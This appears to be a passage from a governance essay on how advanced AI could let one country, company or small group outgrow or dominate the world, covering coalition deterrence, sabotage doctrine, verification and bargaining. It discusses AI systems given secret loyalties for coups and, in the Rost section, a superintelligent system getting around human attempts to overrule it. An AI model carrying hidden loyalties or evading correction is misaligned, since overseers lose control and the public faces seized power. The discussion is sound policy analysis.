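Davidson thinks that leading in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (The American share is now 25 percent, so it cannot itself rise eightfold. But American output is a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives a share of 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half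 of world output.

No country can make advanced chips alone, so ending trade would do serious economic damage. In one of Davidson's examples, a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy then doubled at least once a year, it would soon recover. A leader that could recover this quickly without trade could demand trade terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

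Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a leading country could use the rest to make a temporary advantage permanent. Suppose a country has 90 percent of world output because its technology is ahead. Others would catch up once technology stopped improving. But if the country takes 90 percent of the solar system's energy before then, it can keep its lead even after they catch up. The long reflection would forbid taking resources in this way, so the leading country would lose more from the restraint than any other.

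Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. For example, it might acquire $1 trillion of machinery and double it every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. He first expected such capital to take about a year to double just after AGI, but later came to think that fast enough growth was more plausible. The company would also need its own government not to intervene.

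### Ruling without workers or soldiers

Rulers today need people to grow food, run ports, collect taxes and carry guns. These people can strike, resign or refuse an order, much as farmers at the tail of a canal can refuse to repair the dam. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, notes that oppressed groups won better treatment partly through persuasion, protest and strikes. Strikes have little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs, and protests become less effective if machines police the streets.

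*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. A company's leaders could build secret loyalty to themselves into systems that an army later adopts. A few people could also keep the best AI to themselves and use it for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. Earlier coup plotters needed many human helpers, any of whom might refuse or warn others. To replace this check, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI for coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful systems.

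A coup inside the leading country would also endanger other countries. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would struggle to outgrow the rest of the world on purpose, because its companies would compete to sell their technology abroad and many citizens would object to shutting out other democracies. A small group that used AI to run the government and economy could stop the sales and ignore the objections. Courts, rival companies and elections within the strongest country may therefore protect foreigners as much as any treaty would.

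### When can a coalition still punish the leader?

An invented example shows how quickly the balance could change. One actor starts with 40 percent of the world's capability, a rough measure that combines economic, technical and military strength. The others share 60 percent. The leader's capability doubles every year, while theirs doubles every two years. After *t* years, the leader's capability divided by everyone else's is

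(40/60) × 2^(*t*/2).

The ratio of the leader to the others reaches 1 after about 1.2 years, when the leader passes all the others combined. After four years, the leader has grown from 40 to 640 and the others from 60 to 240, so the leader holds about 73 percent of the total. The table shows the results for different growth rates.

| Leader doubles every | Others double every | Leader passes all others after | Leader's share after four years |
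|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 years | 5 months | 98% |
| 1 year | 2 years | 1.2 years | 73% |
| 1 year | 15 months | 2.9 years | 54% |
| 1 year | 1 year | Never | 40% |
| 2 years | 1 year | Never | 14% |

The others may still be able to punish the leader after it passes them, because wrecking a data centre or withholding a vital machine can take much less strength than building an AI industry. But they may lose that ability earlier if some of them refuse to join. The next table shows how long a coalition can act, depending on who joins and how strong it must be compared with the leader. The leader again starts with 40 percent and doubles every year.

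| Share of the others' capability that joins | Strength needed, compared with the leader's | Time left if others double every 2 years | Time left if others double every 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Equal | 1.2 years | 2.9 years |
| Three quarters | Equal | 4 months | 10 months |
| Half | Equal | None | None |
| All | A quarter | 5.2 years | 12.9 years |
| Half | A quarter | 3.2 years | 7.9 years |

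In the main example, the leader's relative strength doubles every two years, so a coalition that needs only a quarter of the leader's strength can punish the leader for four years longer than one that needs equal strength. Any fixed advantage of this kind only delays the loss of the coalition's power to punish. The coalition can keep that power indefinitely only if the growth rates converge, or if there is something the leader can never replace or defend.

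One close rival can restrain a leader more than many distant ones. Suppose the leader starts with 40 percent of the total and a rival with 30 percent, and both double their holdings every year, while the other actors double theirs every two years. The leader then takes 3.2 years to pass everyone else combined, and its share never rises above 57 percent. However, the rival may prefer to split the benefits with the leader rather than defend the weaker actors.

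### Copying the leader and withholding parts

Davidson thinks the best objection to his own argument is that others can copy what the leader invents. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century by adopting existing technology, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built on American companies' training techniques to make its R1 model. AI companies would also want foreign customers. An American system might teach German workers to make robots in German factories, and those robots would then make more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies badly wanted.

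A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would fall sharply once AI systems replaced human staff, because rivals would have no employees to hire or bribe. The commenter thought a company's AI would also become much harder to hack. The argument is weaker for products sold abroad, since a buyer can take a robot apart.

Copying also protects the others less when technology improves faster. Suppose the leader has 40 percent of the world's resources, and the others have 60 percent but use the leader's technology from a year earlier. If technology doubles what resources can achieve each year, the others' effective strength is 30 against the leader's 40, and the leader holds a steady 57 percent of the total. If the doubling happens every month, the others are twelve doublings behind and the leader holds more than 99.9 percent. At that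 pace, even a three-month delay would leave the leader with 84 percent.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, suggests that other countries could threaten war or restrict essential chip-making components to get access to the leader's AI. The threat to restrict components works only until the leader can make its own, and it fails if every country in the supply chain has already joined the leader's side.

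Members of a winning bloc have reason to worry that a smaller bloc could later exclude them. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, and then 26 of the winners could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join the first bloc. But Davidson thinks a shared ideology could convince members that nobody will exclude them later, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

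### Deterrence by sabotage

The most developed proposal for restraining a leader relies on the threat of sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a major power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would fear that the rival might use the system to dominate it, or lose control of the system and cause a disaster. Each side would therefore threaten to disable a dangerous project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

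Sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks, tampering with models and, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres or chip supplies. States have sabotaged dangerous projects before, as the Allies did to Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the United States and Israel did to Iran's. A regime of mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and had the means to disrupt it.

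Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states met both conditions. Leading AI projects needed data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and most developers' security was lax. Unlike a state retaliating with nuclear weapons, a saboteur acts before its rival succeeds, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The threat can also work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

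Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up an AI project loses about as much as it would if a rival destroyed it. Suppose a bid for superintelligence costs 5, would be worth 100, and has a one-in-ten chance of surviving sabotage. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so a purely selfish leader would try. If failure also brings a penalty of 10, such as the loss of other data centres, the expected result falls to 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, and the leader does better by holding back.

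Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to try. The rival has to spend money on defences, which slows its research, and a refusal to negotiate reveals its intentions. They want states to reserve the most serious threats for particular activities, above all fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. David Abecassis objects that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years.

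Extreme inequality weakens the threat of sabotage because the leader becomes harder to spy on and better defended. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and that this would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves think superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. Sabotage can therefore stop a leader from gaining an overwhelming advantage, but may do little once the leader has it.

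Meanwhile, the leader could keep sabotaging everyone else. It could destroy any new project that might compete with its own and call this enforcing the shared restraint, which would then apply only to weaker actors.

Even a balanced standoff would be a poor basis for 10,000 years of reflection. A standoff with a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century. A 90 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years would require an annual risk of about 1 in 95,000. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that a standoff would prevent a destabilising race for some years while states build a more verifiable system.

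### Inspecting what nobody can follow

Verification could replace some of this spying and sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja favour checks on the location of computer chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. In principle, an AI inspector could report whether it had found a banned activity without revealing a company's other secrets. But inspection and punishment are separate powers, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. An inspector may also not understand what it is examining.

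In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. A central bank knows more about money than most legislators, but legislators can hire economists and see whether inflation is on target. Even if the bank explains itself badly, they can question or replace its officials.

Rost then imagines giving a superintelligent AI system a limited public role, such as checking compliance with a treaty. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job and that human institutions have the legal power to shut it down. He assesses the arrangement on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, openness to correction, freedom from domination, limits on scope, and resilience. He finds structural failures in four of them.

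Two of these failures may have institutional remedies. Independent reviewers could stop the system from expanding its role, and several AI systems could check each other so that one failure would not make the whole arrangement fail. Rost thinks the other two need new theory. Citizens cannot accept or reject reasons that no human can follow, and a legal right to overrule the system is of little use if the system can get around any attempt to exercise it.

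Under such inequality, several checks can also fail for the same reason, as they can on the coast where the same families own the boats in every harbour. A legislature that cannot evaluate the system's work cannot judge its explanations, know when to punish it or contest its decisions.

An AI system defined as beyond human understanding predictably fails tests that require understanding. Rost answers that existing institutions get varied results on his tests, so the tests do not guarantee failure. But he illustrates each dimension with a different institution, such as a central bank for accountability and the European Commission for domination, so his examples do not directly show that all six dimensions operate as independent checks on any one institution.

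His case also differs from a world of unequal post-AGI actors because it has one superintelligent authority and human overseers. He leaves designs with several such systems to be treated separately. A weaker state's AI may be a year behind the leader's but still able to explain much of what the leader's AI does. The weaker state loses that protection if it rents its AI from the leader, because its courts, inspectors and generals would all depend on the actor they were supposed to check.

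Some breaches can be detected with little technical understanding. A weak state with a telescope can see a fleet leaving for the asteroids without knowing how the engines work. Rules about visible actions may therefore hold up better than rules about what AI systems are allowed to think or plan, although the weak state would still need a way to stop the fleet.

### Bargains between actors who want different things

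Actors of unequal strength may still be able to agree if they value different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine one group that wants a pleasant, familiar kind of society and another that wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group took the Milky Way and the second took all the other galaxies within reach, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also trade because they care about different places, want resources at different times or feel differently about risk.

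Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* compares such deals with a fight in which the winner takes everything. Suppose dividing the galaxies would give each group 95 out of a possible 100, measured by its own values. If the stronger group has a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, fighting gives it an expected 90 and the weaker group 10, so both prefer the deal. If its chance of winning rises to 99 percent, the stronger group prefers to fight unless fighting would cause it large enough losses or the deal improves.

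The weaker group can then ask only for things that the stronger group values at less than 1 out of 100. That could still be a huge amount if the stronger group barely cares about distant galaxies. But if both want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, the weaker group can expect almost nothing. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who mostly cares about the environment.

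Bargaining also gives actors a reason to make threats. For example, if one actor cares about animals and another does not, the second can threaten to mistreat animals unless the first hands over resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that carrying out even a small share of such threats could destroy much of the future's value, particularly if bad outcomes matter more than good ones. They also doubt that all sides would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats. A very strong actor could make more threats and have less to fear in return.

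Moorhouse and MacAskill hope that superintelligence will make contracts impossible to break. A leader has more reason to sign one while it needs other people's chips, labour or consent than afterwards. In the main example above, the others have more capability than the leader for about 14 months, so an agreement made after that would depend more on the leader's goodwill. Moorhouse and MacAskill also count concentrated power as an obstacle to good bargains, because a few powerful people are less likely to include anyone with the right moral view.

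MacAskill had earlier suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. Even the weakest person would then have something valuable to offer. But he noted that enforcing the shares might be difficult and was unsure this would be the best process.

### A single world authority

A world authority stronger than any of its members would have advantages over a sabotage standoff. It could restrain the leader, settle disputes over the sky, inspect every data centre and stop a fleet before launch. It would also reduce the risk of war between rivals that fear one another's AI.

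But the authority would need superior strength of its own, which might come from the strongest actor. MacAskill and Hadshar describe how the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeys. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other armies and stop rivals from building their own. The board would then choose whether to share power. They say this outcome would depend on AI progress being fast, sustained and concentrated in one project.

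They would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to run such a project under temporary rules, which the members would have to renegotiate after a certain number of years. If one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. Each country's votes would be fixed in advance so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Votes would depend partly on population, since giving every country equal votes would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. Countries outside the project would get major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, but authoritarian countries would get little formal power.

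MacAskill and Hadshar defend leaving some countries out by comparing how many people each arrangement represents. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending the coalition to all 8 billion multiplies it by only 80. They also think the United States would refuse a fully global democracy and might go ahead alone. But their comparison measures the variety of views in the coalition, and more variety there gives the excluded billions no way to enforce the promises made to them. A guarantee of sovereignty is credible only if the excluded countries could do something about a breach.

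Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any one country trying to monopolise superintelligence, because rivals would have strong reasons to sabotage the attempt. A coalition might provoke less opposition if it shared the benefits widely. However, it could also frighten outsiders more, since it would combine several countries' strength and leave fewer countries able to resist.

Both arrangements therefore need members or outsiders who can correct the strongest actor. If a coalition forms while several members can still enforce its rules, a central authority may keep the strongest member within agreed limits better than a loose group of states could. A coalition that forms after one actor has pulled far ahead may only formalize that actor's dominance. A central authority would also have to remain honest and open to correction for thousands of years, and its mistakes would affect everyone at once.

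Handing the authority to AI would not remove the problem. MacAskill considered it reckless to tell highly capable AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted the AI to offer arguments and people to make the judgements, perhaps with decisions passing gradually to the AI over a very long time.

### A leader that keeps the restraint

A dominant actor could still exercise restraint. It might leave the asteroids alone, open its data centres to inspectors and refuse to use its AI to control other countries. Its reasons might be that it is unsure of its own values, that it wants to avoid desperate attacks by frightened rivals, or that its citizens insist. Weaker actors would then keep far more of their future than under a leader that stopped foreign fleets while launching its own.

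Their position would still be insecure. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that an actor dominates others if it can interfere in their lives unchecked, even if it never does. By that standard, a generous leader dominates the others as much as a greedy one does. But a leader that obeys the same limits as everyone else is not taking a share that reflects its strength. This would therefore not yet be rule by the strongest, though the leader's successor might change that.

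Before the gap became too wide, the other states could look for evidence that the leader intends to keep the restraint. A leader with that intention can let foreign inspectors into its own data centres first, give weaker states control of parts it needs, and accept penalties that they can impose without its consent. A leader that plans to exempt itself has more to lose by making such commitments. While nobody can reach the asteroids, a leader gives up little by promising to leave them alone, but it would give up some control immediately if it gave another state the ability to ground its rockets.
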